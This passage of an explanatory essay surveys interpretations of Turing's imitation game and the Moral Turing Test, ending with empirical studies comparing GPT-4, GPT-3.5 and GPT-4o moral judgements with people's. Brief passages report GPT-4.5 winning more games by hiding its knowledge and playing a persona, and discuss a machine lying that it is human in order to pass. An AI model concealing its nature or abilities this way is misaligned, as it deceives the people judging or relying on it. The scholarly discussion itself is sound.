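The philosopher James Moor interpreted the test as a source of inductive evidence. We believe that other people think because this belief helps us explain their actions, and Moor saw no reason why we could not learn about a computer's thinking in the same way. Passing a rigorous test would be good evidence, though not proof, that a machine thinks. This interpretation fits fair play well, because we would judge people and machines by the same sort of inference. It also fits Turing's oral examination. Proudfoot objects that Turing was not trying to discover how a machine produces its answers. She quotes his 1952 comment that once we see cause and effect at work in a brain, we regard it as "unimaginative donkey-work". But that comment is about how people react to a mechanism they understand, and Turing could have made it while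 believing that the mechanism matters.

Proudfoot's interpretation starts from the "emotional concept" of 1948. She takes Turing to mean what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, which applies to a thing partly because of how people respond to it. Colour is the standard example. On one theory, an object is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Proudfoot attributes a similar criterion to Turing for computers. Informally, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a real imitation game on any subject. The word "average" excludes experts on machines, and "real" excludes a machine that looks up its replies in an impossibly large table of conversations. Meeting the criterion is sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so a thinking machine might still fail.

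This explains why Turing made so much depend on the interrogator. It also explains how he could replace "Can machines think?" with a question about a game, which otherwise looks like a change of subject. Proudfoot finds the same move in Turing's discussion of free will, where he replaced the question of whether a machine can originate anything with the question of whether it can take us by surprise.

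Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves take "emotional" in its everyday sense. They think Turing was warning against prejudice in judgements of intelligence, which would make the 1948 report another plea for fair play. Proudfoot replies that Turing used the word in three ways. He dismissed some objections to machine intelligence as "purely emotional", meaning that no argument could overcome them. He also applied the word to the pleasure and pain signals a teacher might use to train a machine. An "emotional concept", she argues, is different from both, and nothing in the section links it to bias. She is right that the word alone does not prove that Turing meant prejudice, but it does not prove response-dependence either, and Turing's phrase about a "temptation to imagine intelligence" could easily describe a mistake.

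Both sides agree that the game should control for bias. Proudfoot notes that an interrogator who tends to see minds everywhere will do so with both respondents, so the tendency should cancel out over enough games. Wheeler says that questioning two respondents together helps make the game fair to the machine. When judges meet respondents one at a time, they regularly mistake people for machines, presumably because they are anxious not to be fooled. If so, Turing's 1952 version, in which a jury questions respondents one at a time, is less fair to the machine than his 1950 version.

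Proudfoot's criterion is only partly compatible with fair play. We call people intelligent without making them play an imitation game, and Proudfoot acknowledges that the machine must conceal its speed and accuracy. But failure proves nothing under her criterion, so it does not count a machine as unintelligent for being too good at arithmetic.

### Is intelligence like red or like water?

Wheeler accepts that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but argues that Proudfoot has the wrong version of the theory. Perhaps there is nothing more to being red than looking red to normal people in normal light. People first identified water by how it looks, feels and tastes, but what makes a liquid water is its chemical structure, H₂O, and something that merely seemed like water would not qualify. On Wheeler's interpretation, the interrogator's verdict identifies a machine as intelligent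 only provisionally. The verdict rests on the presumption that the machine has the computational organisation that intelligence consists in, and we can withdraw the verdict if we find that the machine lacks it.

Wheeler thinks Proudfoot is committed to treating intelligence like red, since she denies that a machine's inner computation could be evidence of it. That view is hard to reconcile with Turing's statement that our judgement depends equally on the properties of the object. It also means that an expert who denies that a machine is intelligent is wrong simply because people who know less disagree. And it may be circular, because judging a machine to be intelligent takes intelligence. The theory of red avoids this problem because it explains being red by sensations, which are not red.

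Proudfoot had said that it would be anachronistic to ask whether Turing meant the concept of intelligence or the property, roughly the distinction Wheeler draws. In 2022 she noted Wheeler's criticism and deferred her answer to a then-forthcoming paper, but she restated her view that no property independent of our responses, including computational structure, is enough by itself for thinking. Such properties could still matter a good deal, so her view partly meets the complaint about the object. But it contradicts Wheeler's claim that the right organisation ultimately decides the question. Wheeler, too, has to add something to Turing's text, because the passages he relies on are mainly about how people react to machines, and Turing does not say in them that intelligence consists in any particular computational organisation.

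Wheeler's version can be fair or unfair, depending on how people use it. If they withdrew their verdict on a machine after looking inside it, but never thought of checking a person the same way, they would need to justify the difference.

### Two tests, or a thought experiment

In *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence* (2000), the philosopher Susan Sterrett argues that the 1950 paper contains two tests that Turing wrongly treated as equivalent. In the first, a man and a machine each try to pass as a woman, and the organisers compare how often they succeed. In the second, the machine tries to pass as a human. Sterrett prefers the first because the man also has to imitate someone. Both players must override their habitual answers and work out what another person would say, and a machine could be good at this without resembling the man.

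Sterrett's first test is the fairest version of the game, since the competitors have the same task and the same scoring. But its human-level bar comes from a parlour game, not from an existing standard of intelligence. Her textual evidence is Turing's opening question, in which the machine takes the man's part. But later in the paper Turing has a man play B, and in 1952 he has the machine pretend to be a man, so he probably did not think he was describing two different tests. Wheeler combines the two tests by having the machine imitate a human being but requiring it to match the man's score.

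Gonçalves, in *The Turing Test is a Thought Experiment* (2023), argues that Turing varied the design of the game to answer specific critics rather than to lay down a protocol. Turing did ask about "imaginable digital computers", and his friend Robin Gandy later described the 1950 paper more as propaganda than as a contribution to philosophy. But Proudfoot points out that Turing repeatedly called the game a test, and Turing had tried the chess version himself. A thought experiment would suit the fair-play reading, because it can expose a prejudice without a pass mark. For example, anyone who imagines a machine answering well in the oral examination has to explain why they would judge a student differently.

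Shlomo Danziger's interpretation is harder to combine with fair play. He thinks Turing held that machines are intelligent if society comes to see them that way, and that success in the game would help bring this about. If society's view determines whether machines are intelligent, a society that refuses to call any machine intelligent cannot be mistaken, however prejudiced it is. Proudfoot rejects the interpretation, citing Turing's dismissal of a Gallup poll as a way to answer whether machines can think.

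### What Turing meant and which test is better

Turing's texts fit together best if he used a benchmark test to argue for fair play. A sceptic may suspect that any test designed for machines is too easy, but a game with the odds against the machine removes that suspicion. Losing such a game also does not show that a machine is unintelligent. This reading is a conjecture, because Turing never explained why he kept the imitation rule after granting that the objection to it was strong. It also relies on his belief that a machine could not play the game well without thinking. That belief is less secure now that GPT-4.5 has won more games by hiding its knowledge.

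Which test people should use is a separate question from what Turing meant. Millican, for example, thinks that Turing highlighted a human-centred idea of intelligence in his test and should have been prepared to abandon that idea. Proudfoot reports that Millican would reserve the word "intelligence" for "sophisticated information processing for some purpose". Settling what Turing meant would not change which machine the bookkeeping firm should choose, or supply the missing scoring rule for conversation.

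## How does the Moral Turing Test work?

The Moral Turing Test (MTT) is a Turing test on moral matters. A machine passes if judges cannot tell it from a human. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the test in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), an article about whether engineers could build a machine that makes or acts on moral decisions, which they call an artificial moral agent. They described three versions, each of which fixes a fault in the one before, but even the last may set too low a standard.

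For more than twenty years, the test was mainly a subject for philosophers. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no earlier systematic trial of any version. In their own trial, American adults compared moral judgements by GPT-4 with judgements by students.

### Getting round moral theory

Allen worked on animal minds, not ethics. He recalls in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 interview, that a leading figure in AI had listed ethical machines among the problems philosophers might help with, and that an AI journal had just invited Allen to write something. He recruited Varner, an ethicist, and started with the technical question of whether a computer could work out what a moral theory such as Immanuel Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's requires.

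Bentham thought the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Kant thought an action has moral worth only if the agent does it out of duty, on a principle that everyone could follow. If a hospital robot tells a patient a lie that leaves everyone happier, a follower of Bentham will approve and a follower of Kant will not. An examiner who graded by either theory would convince only people who already accepted that theory. Bentham's theory is also hard to apply because, as Allen says, nobody has enough time to compute all the consequences of an action.

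Turing replaced a similar dispute about the word "think" with a game, and Allen, Varner and Zinser did the same for "moral". They wrote that if interrogators cannot identify the machine more often than they would by chance, then the machine is "on this criterion, a moral agent".

The qualifier "on this criterion" matters because many philosophers require more for moral agency. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, count something as a moral agent only if people can appropriately hold it responsible for its actions. It must do the right thing for the right reasons, and it must also be alive and self-aware. They prefer to check such requirements separately and reject any single litmus test, including the MTT. By their definition, a machine could not become a moral agent just by passing as human in conversation, however long it did so.

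Allen later uses more modest terms. In the interview, he distinguishes operational morality, where the designers have made the moral decisions in advance, from functional morality, where the machine itself has some capacity to notice what matters morally and choose accordingly. He adds that functional morality may fall short of full human moral agency. Passing the MTT is much easier to defend as evidence of functional morality than of full agency.

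### Talking about morality

The original version is Turing's game with the questions limited to moral matters, such as whether a nurse may lie to a dying patient, and why. The interrogators still only have to identify the machine, not judge which answer is right, so followers of Kant and Bentham can sit on the same panel despite their disagreement about moral theory. But this means the panel never assesses the respondents' morals, and a machine could pass by giving answers as callous as the human's.

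Allen, Varner and Zinser worried that a conversation rewards whoever is good at explaining their reasons. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, notes that this emphasis suits a duty-based theory like Kant's, in which the agent's reasoning is part of what makes an action good. It doesn't suit a theory that judges actions by their results. It also seems wrong to anyone who thinks a small child can do something kind without being able to say why it was kind.

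Contributors to a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, *Sponsor a "morality turing test" contest*, argued that the test could wrongly pass or fail a candidate. A psychopath could pass, since talking well about morality requires only knowledge of it. A decent machine could fail by saying something controversial, for example if religious judges took its atheism as a sign that it lacked part of human morality. It could also fail by pointing out an awkward consequence of a belief that people prefer not to think through.

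Honesty is a particular problem for the test. Antipov points out that the answer to "Are you a machine?" is either truthful or a lie, even though the question is not about morality. To answer it, a machine must either give itself away or lie in order to qualify as a moral agent. The organisers could forbid the question, but an interrogator could get much the same information by asking about the respondent's childhood or what it feels guilty about.

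### Comparing actions

Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested shifting the emphasis from talk to conduct by giving the interrogator pairs of descriptions. Each pair describes an actual, morally significant action by a human and one by an artificial moral agent, with every reference that would identify the agents removed. The interrogator says which agent is the machine, and the machine fails if interrogators are right more often than chance.

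Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that neither of these versions tests moral action, because calling an act right or wrong is different from performing it. Someone who never helps anyone can still correctly say that Mr X did a good thing when he helped Mr Y. The objection is sound for the conversation version, but it mostly doesn't apply to the version with descriptions, where the interrogator reads about what the machine did, not its opinion of those acts.

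Thomas and Hussain are right, though, that a description of an action is not the action, and somebody has to decide what to include in it. Suppose a man and a robot each enter a burning house to rescue a child. The man risks his life, while the robot risks an expensive repair. If the organisers mention this difference, they identify the robot, but if they omit it, they hide a fact that bears on how brave the rescue was. Blinding works well when the agent's nature is irrelevant to the judgement, but in ethics the agent's nature is sometimes relevant.

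Allen, Varner and Zinser found a more basic fault. The interrogator might recognise the machine because it consistently behaves better than a human would. If people keep some of the lost wallets they find and the machine returns them all, an attentive interrogator will soon learn to identify the machine as the one that returns the wallet. The machine would then fail a moral test for being honest, much as the flawless bookkeeper failed the benchmark test for being too good at arithmetic.

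### Asking which agent is less moral

The comparative Moral Turing Test (cMTT) uses the same paired descriptions, but judges say whether one of the two unnamed agents is less moral than the other instead of trying to identify the machine. According to Antipov, who cites the original article, the machine passes if judges do not pick it as the less moral agent significantly more often than they pick the human. A machine that returns every wallet therefore does well even if all the judges can guess that it is a machine.

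Later writers have stated the pass rule differently. For Aharoni and colleagues, the machine passes if judges rate its moral quality at least as high as the human's. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, describe a comparison meant to establish which agent is "unfailingly more moral". These rules can give different verdicts. If judges name the machine as less moral in 55 pairs out of 100, it passes under the rule Antipov cites, because guessing could easily produce that result. But it has done slightly worse than the human, and a machine that is worse in even one pair is not unfailingly more moral.

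The rule Antipov cites also makes a short test easier to pass. If judges compared only ten pairs and named the machine as less moral in eight, the difference would still fall just short of significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Organisers who want a pass to mean that the machine is about as good as a person need many pairs, and should state in advance how much worse than the person the machine may be.

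Another drawback of the new question is that it reintroduces moral theory, because judges must decide who behaved worse and may use different theories to do so. Suppose that in every pair the machine tells a kind lie and the human tells a painful truth. If half the judges follow Bentham and half follow Kant, the first half will say the human behaved worse and the second half will say the machine did. The machine will pass because the judges disagree, even though half of them think it behaved worse every time.

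Allen's interview contains a partial answer. He says there is a surprising amount of agreement in practical ethics, and that a utilitarian, a Kantian, a Christian and a Buddhist can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train. Such agreement should make the verdicts reliable in clear cases. But a sensible machine and a sensible person will usually do the same thing in those cases, so the judges have little to compare. The two are more likely to act differently in hard cases, where judges disagree.

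The comparative test may also set the bar too low. People lie and break promises, and a machine could pass while doing so just as often. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm say it is reasonable to demand more of machines than of people, since we want machines to be reliable and not to be distracted by irrelevant things, as people are, when deciding what to do. Organisers could tighten the rule so that a machine fails if it is judged less moral than the person in even one pairing. But a single eccentric judge could then fail a good machine, and a machine paired with an immoral person would still only have to be no worse than that person.

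### What Allen thought of the test later

The philosopher Anthony Beavers notes in *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* that Allen took up the MTT again in *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book written with Wendell Wallach, a scholar of the ethics of technology. In a 2012 paper, which Antipov summarises, Allen and Wallach accepted that no single MTT covers every context an artificial moral agent might face, because engineers build and test such a machine for a particular task. They also accepted that the traditional ways of assessing linguistic ability are not enough to assess moral ability.

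Antipov thinks that this second admission invalidates the MTT, whose design, he says, measures only verbal ability. That criticism is fair to the conversation version but hard to reconcile with his own account of the cMTT, in which judges read about what each agent did. Limiting the test to one task matters more, because it considerably narrows the claim made in 2000, already qualified by "on this criterion", that a machine which passes is a moral agent. A machine that tells relatives about a patient's condition no worse than a nurse would has shown something useful about that job.

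### Variants

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm adopt what they call an "as if" approach. They argue that we call a woman generous because she behaves generously, so it is reasonable to ask why we should demand anything else of a robot. They acknowledge that Aristotle and Kant would object, since both distinguished being good from merely acting well. They reply that inner states may matter, but that we have access only to performance when we judge people or machines. Even so, they treat passing the MTT as only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. A robot can pass without free choice, though it needs a representation of what it means to choose freely.

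Gerdes and Øhrstrøm borrow this representation from the logician Arthur Prior. In their example, an agent in situation S₀ can bring about S₁ or S₂ tomorrow. Each of these can continue in two ways, so there are four possible histories. The agent needs a procedure for evaluating these histories before it can work out what it ought to do now. Prior thought that a present duty would follow automatically from a complete description of the situation and of the relevant moral rules. Since nobody can have such a complete description, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm restrict the robot to a limited domain, and they concede that one can probably always find a case outside that domain in which the robot fails.

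Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, compare the machine with ethicists instead of ordinary people. In their Ethical Turing Test, the organisers give dilemmas to both, and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicists'. *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview with the Andersons, describes their aim as ethical agents that do not copy the "imperfect" patterns of human behaviour. The Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values* reports that they also disagree with deriving moral standards from popular consensus. Their test sets a higher standard than the cMTT, but a machine would lose marks for an answer that took account of something the ethicists had missed. The result also depends on which ethicists the organisers choose, since Kantians would supply different answers from utilitarians.

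James Moor proposed a test of ethical competence. Antipov describes it as a set of scenarios that avoid paradoxes and yes-or-no choices, with responses graded from less to more ethical and compared with what people decide in similar conditions. The machine must also explain its decision rationally and convincingly. This again rewards machines for articulating their reasons, which the action version was meant to avoid, although a hospital or a court might well want the explanation anyway.

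Roman Krzanowski and Kamil Trombik drop the comparison with humans and instead require a machine to explain its decisions, cope with difficult simulated situations, go through trials in everyday conditions and finally work without supervision. One of their models for a difficult situation is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which a researcher told people to give a stranger what they thought were electric shocks. They claim that a machine that passes is ethically safe, meaning that it does no harm, but not that it is moral.

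Thomas and Hussain's complaint suggests a test in which judges watch real actions. *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test* reports a roughly similar experiment with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, in which people tried to tell from its behaviour whether a human was controlling it. The experimenters were interested in animal social behaviour and in what would lead people to treat a machine as having moral value, so AIBO had no moral decisions to make. A moral version would need situations in which the robot could really help or harm someone, and the organisers would have to prevent any harm without the robot knowing that they would.

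The MTT is about how a machine behaves, whereas Robert Sparrow's similarly named test is about what we owe to a machine. In *The Turing triage test* (2004), Sparrow imagines a hospital emergency in which a doctor can save only one of two patients, and then replaces one patient with an AI. He argues that machines will have moral standing comparable to ours when the doctor still faces the same kind of dilemma after the replacement. Moral standing doesn't require passing the MTT, since a newborn baby has moral standing but would fail every version of the test.

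### One hundred pairs

Suppose a care home wants a machine to handle residents' requests at night. In a trial, the machine and a night worker each respond to the same 100 situations, such as a resident who asks for an extra sleeping pill or a caller who wants someone's test results. An editor describes all the responses in the same style and removes anything that would show who made them. Three panels then read the descriptions, with a different judge for each pair. The figures are invented.

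The judges on one panel correctly identify the machine in 62 of 100 pairs. If they had all been guessing, a result at least this far from 50 in either direction would occur about 2 per cent of the time (two-sided binomial test, p ≈ 0.02). By the usual 5 per cent standard, they can tell the machine from the human, so the machine fails the MTT, though it would have passed if they had been right in 60.

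Another panel must choose the less moral agent in each pair. These judges choose the machine in 35 pairs and the night worker in 65, so the machine easily passes the cMTT and the night worker comes out significantly worse. This may be the situation that Allen, Varner and Zinser had in mind, where judges recognise a machine by its better behaviour, but the totals can't prove it. The judges may instead have recognised the machine by some habit unrelated to morals that the editor failed to remove.

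The last panel ignores the pairing and marks each response acceptable or unacceptable under the home's written rules for staff. The rules require at least 80 acceptable responses out of 100. The machine gets 74 and the night worker gets 60, so both fail. The table shows how their responses might have overlapped.

| | Worker acceptable | Worker unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine acceptable | 45 | 29 | 74 |
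| Machine unacceptable | 15 | 11 | 26 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In 15 situations the machine behaved unacceptably and the night worker did not, and in another 11 both behaved unacceptably. The cMTT result does not show this. In those 11 situations the judges still had to name one agent as less moral, and whenever they named the worker, the machine's result improved even though the machine had also behaved unacceptably.

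Suppose the home repeats the trial with a more careful worker, who gives 95 acceptable responses. The machine behaves as before and would still score 74 under the written rules, but judges might name it as less moral in 65 pairs, and it would then fail the cMTT.

### Benchmark or fair play?

Estrada classed the MTT as a benchmark test, and he was right about the two versions in which judges try to identify the machine. In both, a machine passes if the judges can't distinguish it from a human, and it gets no credit for behaving well. The AIBO experiment works the same way.

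The cMTT is harder to classify. Judges ask the same moral question about both agents without knowing which is which, as a fair-play test requires, and the machine gains nothing by resembling a human. But the pass mark is the human's performance, rather than a standard that people already have to meet. The test therefore requires human-level performance, and the machine's result can change if the home replaces the night worker it is compared with.

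The variants are harder to classify as benchmark or fair-play tests. The Ethical Turing Test uses expert opinion as its benchmark, but it would be close to a fair-play test if human carers had to match the same ethicists to keep their jobs. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm describe the MTT as a test of whether a robot acts at least according to the ethical standards that human society normally considers acceptable. Taken literally, this is a fair-play standard, and a robot could meet it while being easy to identify as a robot. They then ask for robots that do better than people, which is a different standard.

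In the example, only the care home's written rules give a fair-play test, and most moral tasks have no such rules. In a 2026 survey, Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik found that researchers have no agreed standards even for evaluating and comparing the ethical competence of machines. For the test to be fair play, the home must also hold its staff to its written rules. If it turns the machine away for scoring 74 but keeps the night worker who scored 60, then its staff do not have to score 80.

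## What have Moral Turing Tests of language models found?

In the first systematic trial of the MTT, published by Aharoni and colleagues in April 2024, GPT-4 failed the MTT but passed a form of the cMTT. Judges rated GPT-4's moral explanations more highly than a student's before they knew that a machine had written any of them. Once told, they could usually identify which were GPT-4's. Later experiments have mostly found the same two results, although the preference for the machine's answers is small and doesn't hold for every kind of question. Most of the models tested came out between 2022 and 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

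### Ten pairs of explanations

Aharoni and colleagues gave 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course ten descriptions of actions and asked them to explain in a few sentences why each was or wasn't wrong. Five of the actions were moral transgressions, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint. The other five broke only a social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Two raters picked the best student answer to each question, partly by how far they agreed with it. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same questions, asked it to answer directly in no more than 600 characters, and kept its first answer to each.

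The selection made the test harder for GPT-4, because its first attempt was compared with the best student answer. But the students were beginners, and the researchers suggest that graduate students or lecturers in philosophy would be a tougher comparison.

The abstract gives the number of judges as 299, but the analysis covers 286. Of the 363 American adults who agreed to take part, 64 did not finish, leaving 299. Another 13 were excluded for failing attention or comprehension questions, and the abstract evidently gives the number before this exclusion.

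In the first half of the survey, judges read each pair of answers side by side without being told that one came from a machine. They answered ten questions about each pair, such as which responder was more morally virtuous, and could choose either answer or neither. GPT-4's lead on each question is the number of times judges preferred its answer minus the number of times they preferred the student's.

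GPT-4 led by an average of three pairs out of ten for intelligence, and by about two for rationality and for how often judges agreed with it. It led by about one pair for virtue, fairness and being a better person, and there was no significant difference for compassion, emotion or bias. A lead of one pair could mean that a judge preferred GPT-4 in four pairs and the student in three, with no preference in the rest. The paper reports a large effect for overall quality, but the statistic measures how consistently judges leaned towards GPT-4 rather than how large their preference was. For the median judge, GPT-4's overall lead was 1.4 pairs.

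A small lead is enough to pass the cMTT. But Allen, Varner and Zinser designed the test to compare actions, and the judges in this study compared two opinions about what a third party had done. GPT-4 condemned a robbery, for example, but the study didn't test whether it would return a lost wallet itself.

### Did GPT-4 give itself away by being better?

In the second half of the survey, the researchers told the judges that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and showed them the same pairs again. Judges picked out GPT-4's answer 71 per cent of the time on average across the ten pairs, and between 58 and 82 per cent of the time on individual pairs. Aharoni and colleagues had predicted that judges would do no better than chance.

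Before they heard about the chatbot, only seven judges had suspected that a machine wrote any of the answers. That figure may be a little low, because the authorship question listed three groups of students and a space for "some other source", so anyone who suspected a machine had to write it in. Even so, most of the judges who later identified GPT-4 had apparently not noticed it when they had no reason to suspect a machine.

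The researchers suggest that judges may have identified GPT-4 because its answers were better, which is the fault in the MTT that the cMTT was meant to fix. Their own data offer some evidence against this. If quality was the clue, judges should have identified GPT-4 most often where they liked its answers most. They preferred its answers more strongly on the moral transgressions than on the breaches of convention, but they identified it slightly less often on the transgressions, about 70 per cent of the time against 73. This evidence is weak because there were only five actions of each kind. Asked how the answers had differed, 70 per cent of judges mentioned word choice and 70 per cent mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324.

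Style may also have raised the quality ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to the study, gives this explanation in its title. In the robbery case, the student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent, hard-working man to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and added that the money would perpetuate a cycle of addiction. The two answers reach the same verdict for overlapping reasons, so a judge who found GPT-4's more intelligent may have been impressed by its vocabulary. An editor could test this by rewriting both answers in the same style before anyone rated them, as in the care home example.

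Aharoni and colleagues do not take the ratings as proof of moral intelligence. They point out that criminal psychopaths can also distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, and they extend the comparison by noting that GPT-4 was rated highly for rationality but not for compassion. But the students were rated no higher for compassion, so the compassion ratings do not show that GPT-4 resembles psychopaths more than the students do.

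### Sixty scenarios, one answer at a time

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used many more answers and had people judge them one at a time. Its 60 scenarios came from the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues. Some are choices with no moral stakes, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others are "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to turn a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. In the "personal" dilemmas, the agent has to do the harm directly, for example by pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

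Thirty people answered every scenario with a yes or no and a written justification. Two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and the newer text-davinci-003, each answered every scenario 30 times. In early 2024, 230 other people, about nine in ten of them in Britain, judged the answers. Each read about 45 answers, roughly half of them by a machine, and knew that some came from people and some from machines. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or a machine wrote it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for every correct guess.

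Judges correctly distinguished davinci-002's answers from people's 64 per cent of the time and davinci-003's 71 per cent of the time, so the newer model was, if anything, easier to spot. Garcia and colleagues describe it as more pedantic and repetitive. In one scenario, a driver must decide whether to leave an injured man by the roadside to protect his leather upholstery. Davinci-003 repeated the question's wording and answered that leaving the man was "not appropriate" because human life matters more than material possessions. Judges learned to associate machines with the word "appropriate", long answers, correct spelling and a lack of first-person pronouns.

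For a third group of judges, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to rewrite the davinci-002 answers in simple language, keeping the same ideas but using under 120 characters and occasional misspellings. Detection fell below 60 per cent but stayed above chance. With a pass mark of 60 per cent, the original answers would have failed and the rewritten ones would have passed, even though the rewriting was meant to change only how the answers looked.

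The models were not told to pass for human when they first answered, and neither was GPT-4 in the American trial. In Jones and Bergen's general conversations, GPT-4.5 did best when its prompt told it to play a particular person. The detection rates for moral answers are therefore little evidence of how a model would do if it were told to pass for human. The readers also could not ask follow-up questions, which might have made the models easier or harder to detect.

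Judges agreed more with people than with the models about scenarios that had no moral stakes, and more with the models about personal dilemmas. They showed no significant preference in impersonal dilemmas. A preprint of the study, *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), said in its abstract that judges preferred the models' assessments "in moral scenarios". The journal version limits the claim to particularly challenging moral scenarios, and even in those the preference was significant only for davinci-003.

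This preference may have had little to do with the quality of the reasoning. The agreement score is the average of two answers, one about the verdict and one about the justification. Davinci-003 was less willing than people to approve of sacrificing someone in a personal dilemma, and judges often disagreed with such sacrifices, so it could have scored higher simply by rejecting them more often. Testing this would require comparing human and machine justifications for the same verdict. The researchers acknowledge that they did not sort the answers by the kind of moral reasoning used, which makes it hard to separate the effects of moral position and language. In the preprint, they described the models as more utilitarian than people, meaning readier to sacrifice one person to save several, but they denied this in the journal version.

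Garcia and colleagues report that the preference for machine answers disappeared after the rewriting, and they suggest that linguistic quality had made the answers more acceptable. But the rewritten answers came from davinci-002, whose original answers judges had not significantly preferred. Rewriting the answers from davinci-003 would have been a better test.

### Agreeing with an answer and guessing its author

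Garcia and colleagues found that judges agreed less with an answer when they thought a machine had written it, whether or not one had. The effect appeared in all three kinds of scenario when the researchers pooled the results for the two models. In the personal dilemmas, it was clear for davinci-002 but not for davinci-003. Rewriting the answers to look human did not remove the effect. The researchers explain it as favouritism towards one's own group, since people may prefer an answer simply because they think another person gave it.

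Judges' disagreement with an answer could also have led them to attribute it to a machine. Nobody assigned authors to the answers at random, so judges had to guess, and a judge who found an answer repellent may have concluded that no human would have written it. Some of the data fit this account. Words about costs and benefits, such as "lives" and "save", were associated with disagreement, and in the rewritten answers judges also treated such words as signs of a machine. Judges who disliked cold calculation and expected it from computers would agree less with answers they attributed to machines, even if they held humans and machines to the same standard.

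An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing all the judges the same answer and telling a random half that a machine wrote it. If that half agreed with it less, the label would be the cause. Without this random labeling, the result is compatible with a double standard but does not establish one.

The American trial avoided the problem in its quality ratings, because judges gave them before they heard about a chatbot. Although the judges had just preferred a chatbot's moral explanations to the best from 68 students, at the end of the survey they rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

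### GPT-4o and the Ethicist

A professional moral philosopher should be harder to beat than undergraduates. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a column in *The New York Times*. The study had GPT-4 answer dilemmas from the column and asked online participants, business students and others how useful they found its advice and Appiah's.

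*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison in two parts. In the first, people compared moral explanations by an OpenAI model with explanations from a representative sample of Americans. They rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes the differences as small. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column. They rated GPT-4o's advice higher than Appiah's on every measure, including moral correctness, except nuance, where the difference was not significant.

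GPT-4o therefore compared well with an expert. However, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports in a summary that participants could still tell its answers from human ones. GPT-4 had shown the same two results a year earlier.

The win over Appiah is harder to interpret. The expert wrote advice, while the raters were members of the public recruited online. If good moral advice sometimes depends on a distinction that most readers miss, those readers will give no credit for it. Researchers can check whether the medical advice that patients liked best was also correct, but for a dilemma about what someone owes an estranged parent, they have only the ratings.

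The paper's title is suitably careful in referring to "perceived" expertise. Dillion and colleagues conclude in the abstract that people may increasingly see such systems as viable sources of moral expertise, and the experiment supports this well. An earlier draft, quoted in Scientific American, went further and claimed that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The magazine also reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such studies because the column's problems are so difficult. The draft's claim needs evidence that the model's advice was good, as well as evidence that readers thought so.

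### Matching people's ratings

Researchers can also test resemblance without asking anyone to compare authors. They ask people and a model to rate how wrong the actions in the same scenarios are, then measure how closely the ratings match. In a 2023 study described by Schröder and colleagues, Dillion and others did this with GPT-3.5 on 464 scenarios from earlier psychological research. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's was 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. Some readers took this as a sign that models could replace human participants in psychology experiments.

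The correlation coefficient, r, compares how far each action lies from the average in the two sets of ratings. If hᵢ is the mean human rating of action i, mᵢ is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all the actions, then

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²].

Correlation doesn't depend on the average ratings, so a model that rated every action two points more harshly than people did could still correlate perfectly with them. So could a model that exaggerated every difference by the same factor.

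Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared moral ratings by text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

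### One changed word

Schröder and colleagues suspected that the 0.95 correlation depended on familiar wording. They chose 30 of the 464 scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes only one letter, to greatly alter the meaning. For example, they changed "shame" to "shave" in "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him".

After exclusions, 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times. One of them, CENTAUR, was a version of Llama-3.1 further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments.

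| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
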